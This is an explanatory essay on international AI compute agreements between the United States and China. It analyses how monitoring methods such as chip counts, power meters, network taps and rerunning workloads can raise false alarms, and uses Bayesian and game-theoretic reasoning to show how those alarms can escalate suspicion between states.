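# False alarms and escalating suspicion in the verification of AI compute agreements

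## What compute agreements are and how their monitors can err

A compute agreement is an agreement between states that limits large-scale AI training or the chips used for it, or requires the parties to declare them. "Compute" means the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. No compute agreement is in force, but several people have drafted or sketched one, mostly with the United States and China in mind. These two states do not trust each other, so each would want to verify the other's compliance. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Some of that evidence would be ambiguous, so a data centre that complied with the agreement would occasionally appear to violate it, and two nuclear-armed rivals would have to decide how to respond.

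### Why the limits fall on computing power

A modern AI model is a set of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To train the model, chips repeatedly pass data through it, measure its errors and adjust the weights slightly, over weeks or months. This whole process is called a training run. Using the finished model, for example to answer questions or write software, is called inference, and the same chips can do it.

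Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb for ordinary language models is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{24}$ FLOP.

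Limits on compute have an advantage over limits on what models can do or what researchers may study, because compute requires hardware that inspectors can look for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that a leading model needs thousands of them, and that they come from a concentrated supply chain. A better training algorithm, by contrast, can be sent by email, and it weakens a compute limit by getting more out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues accept this and would restrict research as well, using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check on the researchers. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. However, a whistleblower's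 account is less solid evidence than a count of chips.

### Three proposals

The most detailed draft agreement is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their November 2025 draft would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. To make these limits verifiable, it would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Inspectors would initially have standing physical access to the chips, though tamper-resistant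 mechanisms on the chips might later take over some of their work.

An H100 can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a real run might achieve half of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about two weeks to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and about four years to reach the upper threshold of $10^{24}$. A thousand would reach the upper threshold in a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen at about $500,000, so a thousand would cost about $31 million. A monitor must therefore be able to find a cluster that is large for a university laboratory but small for a state.

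The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different scheme, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The paper recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A relies heavily on slowing the improvement of algorithms and keeping research ideas open to the public, while the stock of data centres keeps growing. Mark Daley's reference case, from August 2026, concerns declared training runs, where the natural question is whether a run matches its declaration.

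The difference matters when judging a suspicious reading. MIRI's draft would ban all very large training runs, so solid evidence of one would establish a violation. Where large runs or growing data centres remain lawful, the same evidence might indicate either a violation or lawful activity.

Whatever the design, a monitor has to establish that declared activity matches its declaration and that nothing large is undeclared. It can check declared activity by visiting the site and comparing the record with the chips' behaviour. For undeclared activity, it has no site or record to start from and must search a whole country for something that may not exist. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and law-enforcement agencies do this by combining supply-chain records, power consumption, informants and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a site that another party has named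 as suspicious).

Their draft also lets the United States and China each verify compliance by their own means. That is probably the only arrangement either would accept, but three sets of analysts could then look at the same building and reach three different conclusions.

### What exists between Washington and Beijing

The nearest thing to a compute agreement in the real world is a dialogue on AI between China and the United States. The first session took place in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites the Chinese commerce ministry. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he and Donald Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text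 has "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. This differs from verification, where a question about compliance goes in the opposite direction, from the state that noticed something odd to the state where it was found. The two governments might eventually use the channel for both purposes, but neither has announced a plan to do so. EconoTimes found that in mid-November public statements still left open who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident, and what either side should do after an alert.

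Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains this commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

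Both governments had confirmed the November round of the AI dialogue for the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. It is unconfirmed whether the round took place or produced anything. An Associated Press survey of US-China relations on 1 December, carried by WPXI as *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, covers the Shenzhen summit and a Trump-Xi meeting due in Miami later that month but does not mention an AI round. This omission is weak evidence either way, since the article is mostly about business conditions.

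The same Associated Press report describes new American curbs on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which Beijing called "economic coercion". The curbs give Chinese companies a commercial reason to be discreet about where their computing power comes from, and a future monitor would find it hard to tell that discretion from an attempt to hide a forbidden training run. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom The Straits Times quotes in its preview of the talks, thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right, false alarms under such a treaty are some way off, although there is already suspicion about the other side's computing power.

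### Two kinds of error

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. It can report a violation that never happened (a false alarm) or fail to flag a real one (a missed violation).

| | No violation has occurred | A violation has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor flags a violation** | False alarm | Correct detection |
| **The monitor flags nothing** | Correct all-clear | Missed violation |

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking whether the record of a training run is genuine, puts the same distinction in mathematical form. A developer submits a specification of the run and a record of what happened, and the check returns "accept" or "reject". Two conditions describe how good the check is:

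$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{honest record}] \ge 1 - \text{FalsePositive}$$

$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{record that violates the specification}] \le \text{FalseNegative}$$

FalsePositive is an upper bound on how often the check rejects honest work, and FalseNegative is an upper bound on how often it accepts dishonest work. A stricter check catches more cheats but also rejects more honest developers. SciCheck's bounds for its statistical tests come from trials and lack the certainty of a cryptographic proof. A state that relied on them would have to assume that the other side's data centres behave like the ones in the trials. The conditions also apply only when there is a record to accept or reject, so they don't cover a run that nobody declared.

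How many false alarms a system produces depends a good deal on what its designers count as an alarm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests ways to detect hidden training from the electric current that chips draw. One check wrongly flagged 0.6% of the short stretches of recording in which a model was producing text as declared. But no false alarm began during that activity on the test day, because the monitor does not raise an alarm for a single flagged stretch. This rule reduces false alarms, but it may also cause the monitor to miss a violation that shows up only briefly.

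How strict a monitor should be depends partly on which error one fears more. A missed violation hurts the state that kept its word while its rival pulled ahead. A false alarm hurts the accused first, and then everybody if the agreement breaks down over it. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. A government that shared their view would presumably want a very sensitive monitor, and would have to accept more false alarms. States that believe more strongly in the danger that justifies the agreement are therefore likely to suspect innocent partners more often.

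The table also leaves out disagreement over what counts as a violation. Two states could agree on every fact about a computing job and still disagree about whether the treaty allows it, and better instruments would not resolve that.

### Minutes and weeks

Nuclear early warning has a famous history of false alarms, and the comparison is useful up to a point. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so an officer who sees one on a screen and the leader above that officer have minutes to decide whether it is real. The pressure is extreme but brief, because if the warning was false, no missile lands and everyone knows within hours that it was false.

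Evidence of covert training (secret training that an agreement forbids or requires to be declared) usually allows more time to respond. By the arithmetic above, a thousand H100s need more than three weeks to pass MIRI's upper threshold, so a government that caught the run early could ask questions or request a visit before deciding anything. But it could not be sure it had caught the run early, because the run might have started a month before. If the run had finished, somebody could copy the weights file to another building.

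A false warning of a missile attack is disproved when no missile lands, but no comparable event shows that a secret training run never happened. An inspector who finds nothing at one site has shown something only about that site on that day, and a suspicious government can always wonder about the next one. A false warning of attack is dangerous because there is so little time to correct it, whereas a false finding of covert training may go uncorrected for years and add suspicion to each later judgement about the same country.

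### From a finding to a crisis

A wrong reading does no harm until someone acts on it. Suppose an American monitor flags a data centre in western China that is in fact running ordinary inference. Analysts must first interpret the reading, and they may well dismiss it. If they judge it suspicious, officials must decide whether to raise it, and whether to do so publicly or privately, perhaps in a consultative commission (a standing body in which treaty parties raise and settle questions of compliance). China then has to persuade people who already doubt it. If its answer does not satisfy Washington, the United States could respond by demanding an inspection, imposing sanctions, withdrawing from the agreement or, at the extreme, resorting to sabotage. China would then react to a punishment it believes it did nothing to deserve.

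A crisis needs every one of these steps to go badly, and this is a reason for some optimism. Take some invented numbers. A monitoring system produces 20 false alarms a year. Analysts take a quarter of them seriously, officials turn 40% of those into accusations, half of the accusations lead to a punitive response, and a fifth of the responses provoke serious retaliation. The expected number of crises is

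$$20 \times 0.25 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.2 \text{ a year,}$$

or one every five years. Halving any one of the five numbers halves the total, so a better consultative commission can do as much good as a better sensor, and might be a great deal cheaper.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats each alarm as independent of earlier ones. In practice, analysts who have already accused a country will probably take the next odd reading from it more seriously, and officials will find the second accusation easier to make than the first. The accused country may also respond in ways that look like guilt. It might restrict inspectors' access because it considers the accusation a slander, or move chips to protect them from the sabotage it now expects. The monitor will report either response as a new finding, so the sequence repeats, and the fractions rise each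 time.

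## How lawful computing can look like secret training

The figure of twenty false alarms a year in that calculation is invented, but researchers have described in some detail the methods that would produce real ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) analyses six ways to check large-scale computing: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Chip inventories and satellite images would support these. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies, so nobody has a record of their false alarms. Any account of their errors has to rest on how the equipment works and how ordinary data centres behave.

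### Missing chips

The simplest check is to count chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors do this at data centres and install cameras to make sure that no chips leave. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because such buildings may be hard to detect. A chip that has left the factory but is not in any monitored building looks suspicious, because a secret cluster would consist of such chips.

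A missing chip may have been thrown away, since chips fail and a technician may discard one without recording its serial number. Owners also go bankrupt, sell equipment second-hand, return it under warranty or keep it in a warehouse until a new building has power. The records are weakest where the manufacturer does not sell directly to the user. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, notes that American rules require exporters to trace chips to their final users, but that enforcement gaps remain around resellers and distributors. C4ADS worries that forbidden buyers can exploit these gaps, but a small company that lawfully bought its chips from a reseller would also be missing from the manufacturer's records.

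Even a thorough search would leave some chips untraced. The AI Futures Project expects that its Plan A could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed some of Plan A's text. Most AI chips are in data centres too big to hide, and customer records lead to most of the others. Suppose a country has 2 million chips and its monitors cannot trace the remaining 1.5%, which is 30,000 chips. If each can do $10^{15}$ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed for 90 days, together they could perform

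$$30{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 9 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP.}$$

OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but outside estimates are around $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. By that estimate, the missing chips could do more than four such training runs in three months. They would pass the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about a day.

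This assumes that all 30,000 chips work and that one organisation has connected them. Neither is likely if the gap has an innocent explanation, since scrapped chips don't work and chips scattered across several thousand offices cannot easily train one large model. But the monitor knows only that the chips are missing. To rule out a violation from the inventory alone, tracing would have to be nearly complete. About 320 chips could reach MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in the same 90 days, so the monitor would have to trace all but 0.016% of the 2 million, a gap roughly ninety times smaller than the one Plan A expects.

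The monitor doesn't know where the 30,000 chips are, but most of their owners presumably do. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the chips cost more than $900 million, and companies don't usually lose equipment worth that much. If the owners do know, asking them should close a good part of the gap.

Plan A's 1.5% also means something different from the one in this example. Astral Codex Ten treats it as the share that China could hide if it tried as hard as possible, not as a forecast of how many chips would go missing by accident. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) quotes the group's related estimate that a competent Chinese effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% confidence interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The group says that its members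 had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain. If scrap and poor records alone left a gap of similar size, an American analyst would see about the same number whether China had cheated competently or not at all.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. They call the discrepancy "material unaccounted for", and they calculate it for a plant over a given period:

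$$\text{material unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

Where a plant handles plutonium as liquid or powder, the measured amount hardly ever matches the records exactly, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the equipment. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the inspections, treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, about 70 kg had collected inside the equipment by 1994. Inspectors could not measure it accurately there, so the operator had to clean it out to show that it was still in the plant.

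Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium powder, because they are solid objects with serial numbers that inspectors can in principle count perfectly. A missing chip is therefore harder to excuse than missing powder, which could be due to an imprecise scale.

### Heat and electricity

Analysts can look for unrecorded chips by searching for buildings that use a lot of electricity. Infrared satellite images show the heat these buildings give off, and ordinary images may show their cooling equipment and substations. A large, hot, undeclared building would attract attention, but it might be a factory, a cryptocurrency mine or a centre for weather simulations. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. If servers and cooling double that, a cluster of a thousand needs about 1.4 megawatts, as much as an ordinary factory or a large hospital might use.

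Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as only a supplement to stronger methods. Some innocent explanations are easy to confirm. For example, anyone can check the output of a cryptocurrency mine quickly and with near-certainty. A physics simulation on AI chips is harder to confirm, because inspectors need a way to check that kind of program.

Inspectors with meters inside a data centre can try to distinguish training from inference by how the power use varies. Training typically keeps many chips busy together for weeks, while inference rises and falls with customers' demand. But a company that uses a model to process millions of documents also keeps its chips busy for long periods, without training anything. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of computing power between training and inference among the things monitors could verify now or in the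 near future. Scher and Thiergart think that sorting work by power use alone is likely to be difficult if a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. They say temporary access to the operator's code would help by giving the monitor correctly labelled examples to learn from. The two judgements may not conflict, since the UN brief also includes audits and software and hardware mechanisms.

### Computing time that does not add up

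Meters also make compute accounting possible. The monitor compares the computing time that a data centre used with the time that its declared work should have taken, and a large remainder suggests undeclared work. Here the comparison with plutonium powder is closer, because there is no simple way to work out from outside how many operations a chip has done. The monitor has to estimate, and one of the methods that Baker and colleagues analyse uses this formula:

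$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{assumed utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software, and training runs commonly achieve about 50%. A cautious monitor will assume a high figure, because an operator who achieved more than the monitor assumed would have spare computing time that the accounts did not show. This is reasonable, but it can make honest operators with lower utilisation appear to have unexplained computing time.

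Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, entirely on lawful work. Its software reaches 35% utilisation, so the company performs and declares about $9.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The monitor assumes 50% utilisation, at which the same work would take only 5.0 million chip-hours. That leaves 2.2 million chip-hours unexplained, enough at 50% utilisation for $3.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, nearly four times MIRI's upper limit. The discrepancy arises only because the company's software is less efficient than the monitor assumed.

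Estimating the operations from power use avoids guessing the utilisation, but an honest operator's declared training can still fail to account for all of them. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. This raises the usual six operations per weight and token to about eight, because the model processes the data forwards twice. A monitor who expected six would find a quarter of the operations unexplained. Power use also depends on a chip's clock speed, its temperature and the cooling available. Meta noticed that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day. In the example above, 1% of the month's chip-hours at 50% utilisation comes to $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is 13 times the $10^{22}$ FLOP at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval.

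Baker and colleagues recognise the danger of false alarms here. They suggest that monitors assume a level of efficiency that operators can reach in practice, and help less efficient operators reach it. They admit that this help would transfer technology. The US Congress seems very unlikely to pay American engineers to speed up Chinese data centres. Some operators also have good reasons to remain inefficient. For example, a service that has to answer users quickly may leave some of its chips' capacity unused.

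### Traffic on the network

Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes using network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable. The proposed taps turn the data into hashes and send only the hashes out of the building. A hash is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data but changes if the data changes. The operator keeps the data. Later the monitor picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed group of computers on the site. These computers rebuild the files and compare them with the operator's account of what its chips were doing. Traffic that did not fit the account would be suspicious.

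A lot of innocent traffic has nothing to do with training or inference. Remote logins by administrators, file transfers, messages that coordinate the servers and other customers' data all travel on the same cable as a model's answers. Cankaya would like all outgoing data to be explicable from the incoming data, but he asks other engineers how feasible that is. He also lists the mix of traffic at AI data centres as an open research question, so a monitor could not yet say how much unexplained traffic is normal. Ordinary networking software may also divide the same data into packets differently each time, so an honest operator who regenerated old traffic instead of storing it could produce hashes that did not match.

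Equipment can also fail. Cankaya counts a check as failed outright if the operator cannot produce data that matches a hash, which could happen because of a dead disk. He calls for an investigation if the data matches but repeating the computation gives a different answer, or if the checking computers produce different results.

The operator also has reason to suspect such faults. A monitor could make its own device fail on purpose, and each failure could leak one bit of secret information. A series of faults in a Chinese data centre might therefore look like cheating to the Americans and espionage to the Chinese, even if the cause was a bad component. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

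### Results that do not reproduce

Monitors can also repeat a sample of the declared work. For training, they start from one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during the run), repeat the training up to the next checkpoint and check whether the weights match. For inference, they rerun a random sample of the original prompts and compare the answers. A different result could mean that the operator used a different model or gave a false account of the data.

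An honest program can give different results from the same input, partly because of rounding. Chips store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, $100 + 0.4$ gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if you add the two small numbers first, you get 0.8, and $100 + 0.8$ rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the graphics processors common in AI run faster if the order can vary. A tiny difference can change a word in a model's output, and all the later words depend on that one.

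Baker and colleagues list five other obstacles to repeating inference exactly. Programs use random numbers on purpose. Computers may round numbers differently, or differ in how they handle numbers too large to store. Hardware occasionally produces errors. Some models send each input to one of several specialised sub-networks, and the choice can depend on which other requests arrived at the same moment.

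All of these have remedies. The operator can record its random seeds (the starting values from which a program generates random numbers), save requests in whole batches and do the arithmetic in whole numbers. Baker and colleagues conclude that repeating inference exactly is feasible. For training, they cite experiments in which the hardware's random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. But the operator has to prepare for the check before it does the work, because it may be unable to recover random seeds it didn't record.

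Hardware errors are the easiest of these causes to quantify. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found up to about 1 error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to about 30. A million devices running all year accumulate $10^6 \times 8{,}760 = 8.76$ billion hours, so at these rates they would have about 9 to 260 errors a year. If "device" means a single memory chip, of which an AI chip contains dozens, the total for a million AI chips would be dozens of times higher.

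A monitor would notice few of these errors. If it repeated 1% of the work, about 99% of the errors would fall outside the sample. If an error occurs while the monitor is repeating the work, running it again will usually resolve the mismatch. An error in the original run is harder to resolve, because every correct repeat will disagree with the operator's record. The operator then has to persuade the monitor that an isolated discrepancy was a fluke.

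Software may well cause more trouble than cosmic rays because there are so many checks. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day. If honest work failed only one check in a million, a system making a million checks a day would produce about 365 false mismatches a year.

### What people report

Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects involve hundreds of people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Monitors could meet employees privately and ask whether the company's declarations match what they have seen. A mismatch would be suspicious, but it could be innocent, because many employees know only their own part of a project. An engineer who remembers using 5,000 chips may be alarmed to find 3,000 in the declaration if she doesn't know that another office declared the rest.

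Some employees may also make false reports because they have a grudge or want a reward. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that payments could encourage false allegations, and suggest paying only when monitors can confirm the allegation independently. This makes lying less profitable but does little to prevent honest mistakes. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, has around 100,000 employees. If one in ten thousand made a mistaken report each year, that company alone would produce about ten false alarms a year.

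Intelligence agencies would add intercepted messages, purchase records and reports from human sources. They would look for secrecy, which is a poor sign of guilt because AI companies hide their methods from competitors and armies hide theirs from almost everyone. Purchase records can also be ambiguous. C4ADS lists a contract at Minzu University of China for a facial recognition server, as part of a "smart classroom" project. It finds the contract particularly worrying because the Chinese government uses facial recognition against ethnic minorities, but the purchase is very weak evidence of an attempt to train a large model. An analyst who already suspected the university of hiding chips might give it too much weight.

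### The attribution problem

Cankaya calls the difficulty of knowing what caused a technical mismatch the "attribution problem". When a hash fails to match, the monitor can't tell from the result alone whether the operator cheated, a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory or the checking software misjudged an unusual case. Untraced chips and unexplained chip-hours are ambiguous in the same way. Readily accepting malfunctions as an excuse makes cheating less risky, but Cankaya warns that if the monitor treats every bug as a deliberate violation, false positives will soon cause the agreement to collapse. He wants engineers to test the system beforehand to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them. That should work reasonably well for bit errors and rounding, but less well for lost paperwork, which depends on how thousands of companies keep their records.

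Waiting until several methods agree is a good defence against false alarms caused by random faults, since a memory error in one building has no effect on a satellite image of another. It is a much weaker defence when one innocent event affects several methods at once.

Suppose a Chinese company moves 2,000 chips to a new data centre and sends in the paperwork six weeks late. The inventory is 2,000 chips short. A satellite image shows heat from an undeclared building. Network taps at the old site recorded an unusually large file transfer just before the move, and an employee tells an interviewer that her manager asked her not to discuss the new site. All four findings are accurate, and each makes the others look worse, but the company's only offence is filing its paperwork late. An analyst who treated them as four independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident that secret training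 had taken place.

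## How often an alarm is wrong, and when to act on one

An analyst's confidence in an alarm should depend on how often the monitor flags real violations, how often it flags innocent activity, and the base rate, which is how common violations are among all the cases checked. Analysts can easily forget the base rate when looking at a single alarming result. In a compute agreement that would probably be a serious mistake, because most data centres would be doing nothing wrong on most days.

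### From an alarm to a probability

Write $V$ for "a violation has occurred" and $A$ for "the monitor has raised an alarm". A vertical bar means "given", so the analyst wants to know $P(V \mid A)$, the probability of a violation given an alarm. Engineers who test a monitor measure something different, $P(A \mid V)$, the probability of an alarm given a violation. The two are related because there are two ways to calculate the chance that both things happen:

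$$P(A) \, P(V \mid A) = P(V) \, P(A \mid V)$$

Dividing by $P(A)$, and splitting $P(A)$ into true and false alarms, gives Bayes' rule:

$$P(V \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid V)\,P(V)}{P(A \mid V)\,P(V) + P(A \mid \text{no } V)\,P(\text{no } V)}$$

In words, the chance that an alarm is real is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms.

Here is an invented example. Monitors make 12,000 checks a year, and each check of innocent activity has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, so they expect 12 false alarms. There is a 1% chance that a violation occurs during the year, and if it does, the monitors have a 90% chance of detecting it. They therefore expect $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$ true alarms a year. The chance that any particular alarm is real is

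$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 12} \approx 0.075\%,$$

or about one in 1,300.

An alarm from this monitor is strong evidence of a violation. An alarm is 900 times as likely when there is a violation as when there isn't (90% against 0.1%), so it multiplies the odds of a violation by 900, a number called the likelihood ratio. But the odds for any one check started at 1 in 1.2 million, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 in 1,300.

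The least certain number in the example is the 1% annual chance that a state breaks the agreement. Engineers can measure a false-alarm rate by running the monitor on honest data centres, but nobody has a record of how often states break compute agreements. An analyst who put the annual chance at 10% would conclude from the same evidence that the alarm had a 0.74% probability of being real, ten times the figure in the example.

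### A second and a third test

The obvious response to an alarm is to check again by another method. Suppose a second test detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent cases, and its errors are independent of the first test's. Each year it would also flag only 0.12 of the 12 false alarms, but 0.0081 of the 0.009 true ones. If both tests flag the same case, the probability of a violation is about 6%. If another such test also flags it, the probability rises to about 86%.

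A monitor that waits for three alarms also misses more real violations. The chance that a violation triggers all three is $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$, so the monitor misses 27% of violations instead of 10%.

The gain also depends heavily on the tests' errors being independent. The company that filed its paperwork late set off four kinds of alarm with that one innocent act. Suppose one in ten of the first test's false alarms has a similar cause, which also sets off the other two tests every time. Each year there would then be 1.2 false alarms that repeated testing could not remove, compared with fewer than 0.009 true alarms.

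| | Tests fail separately, 1% chance of a violation a year | Tests fail separately, 10% chance | One false alarm in ten fools every test, 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First test flags the case** | 0.075% | 0.74% | 0.075% |
| **First two tests flag it** | 6% | 40% | 0.6% |
| **All three flag it** | 86% | 98% | 0.6% |

With the shared flaw, the third test adds nothing. Three alarms would mean even a 50% chance of a violation only if the flaw caused fewer than about one in 2,000 of the first test's false alarms. A test that the flaw cannot affect would help more, even if it were fairly poor. If a visit to the new building had a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting a violation, and the same 90% chance of finding a real one, a positive result would raise the chance of a violation from 0.6% to about 10%.

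Baker and colleagues describe their six ways of monitoring as "largely independent" and say that each could verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully. This is mainly a claim about catching cheats, since someone who defeats the power meters still has to get past the whistleblowers. Even so, an innocent event that causes a false alarm on the power meters might also cause one on the network taps, and engineers would have to test both with innocent events to find out.

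Nuclear test monitoring has had a shared flaw of this kind. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials later accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit. Arms Control Wonk (2019), a blog on nuclear policy, describes a history of misjudged Soviet yields and false charges. Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the magnitude of its tremor, using a formula that depends on the local rock. American estimates had relied on experience in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the energy than at the main Soviet site. Suppose this makes every Soviet test look 0.3 magnitude units too strong, and that magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. The estimate will then be too high by a factor of $10^{0.3/0.75} \approx 2.5$, and a lawful 100-kiloton test will look like a 250-kiloton violation.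 Readings from twenty more stations would not correct this error if analysts applied the same formula to all of them.

### When an alarm justifies action

A government does not need to be certain before it acts. Let $p$ be the probability of a violation, $L_{\text{false}}$ the loss from acting against an innocent state and $L_{\text{miss}}$ the loss from failing to act against a guilty one. If the government acts, its expected loss is $(1-p)\,L_{\text{false}}$. If it does nothing, its expected loss is $p\,L_{\text{miss}}$. Acting is better when

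$$(1-p)\,L_{\text{false}} < p\,L_{\text{miss}}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L_{\text{false}}}{L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 20 times worse than a wrongful action, the threshold for acting is $1/21$, or about 5%. In the invented example, one alarm would fall far short of this, but two independent alarms would just pass it. A government that acted on two alarms would be right by its own values, even though about 94% of the states it punished would be innocent.

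The threshold is different for each action. A private question to the other government does very little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If a mistaken question does a hundredth as much harm as a wrongful sanction, and asking would prevent the same loss, the threshold for asking is about 0.05%, and a single alarm is enough to justify it.

Actions that could start a war are another matter. A guilty state might fight back as readily as an innocent one, so the risk of war counts against acting in both cases. If $C$ is the expected cost of that risk, the condition becomes

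$$p > \frac{L_{\text{false}} + C}{L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{miss}}}.$$

Suppose a wrongful action that stays peaceful does 1 unit of harm, a miss does 20 and a war does 1,000. If acting has a 1% chance of starting a war, then $C = 10$ and the threshold rises from 5% to 52%. At 2%, $C = 20$ and the threshold is 100%. If the risk of war is any higher, the government should not act even if it has proof of a violation.

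This conclusion depends on a war being fifty times worse than a miss. A government that believes, as MIRI's researchers do, that one secret training run could kill everyone might rate a miss as bad as a war, at 1,000. With a 1% risk of war, its threshold would be only 1.1%, and two alarms would justify an action that a government using the earlier rating would not consider until a third. Both governments could be applying the formula correctly, and better monitoring would not bring their thresholds closer together.

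The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for another test. Large training runs take weeks, so there is often time for one. After two alarms the probability in the example is 6%. A third test would raise that to 86% if it flagged the case, or lower it to 0.7% if it did not. Either result would make the decision easier, provided the run did not finish in the meantime.

### The violator chooses too

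A state that is thinking of cheating will look at the monitoring first, and its decision will depend partly on how the monitor responds to alarms. The base rate of cheating therefore depends on the monitoring too, although so far we have treated it as fixed, like the rate of a disease. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) starts with ordinary hypothesis testing and makes the inspected party a player who chooses whether to break the rules. It applies the method to the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material.

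Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile for a state if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If the penalty is twice the gain from a successful violation, and $c$ is the chance that a violation leads to punishment, cheating is not worthwhile when $2c > 1 - c$, so $c$ has to be more than one third.

The chance of punishment depends on what the inspector does with alarms. If the inspector ignores them because nearly all are false, the state can cheat safely and will, until violations are common enough to make alarms worth acting on. If the inspector acts on every alarm, the state stops cheating and nearly all alarms are false again. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing, the state cheats just often enough to make the inspector indifferent between acting on an alarm and ignoring it, and the inspector acts just often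 enough to make the state indifferent between cheating and complying.

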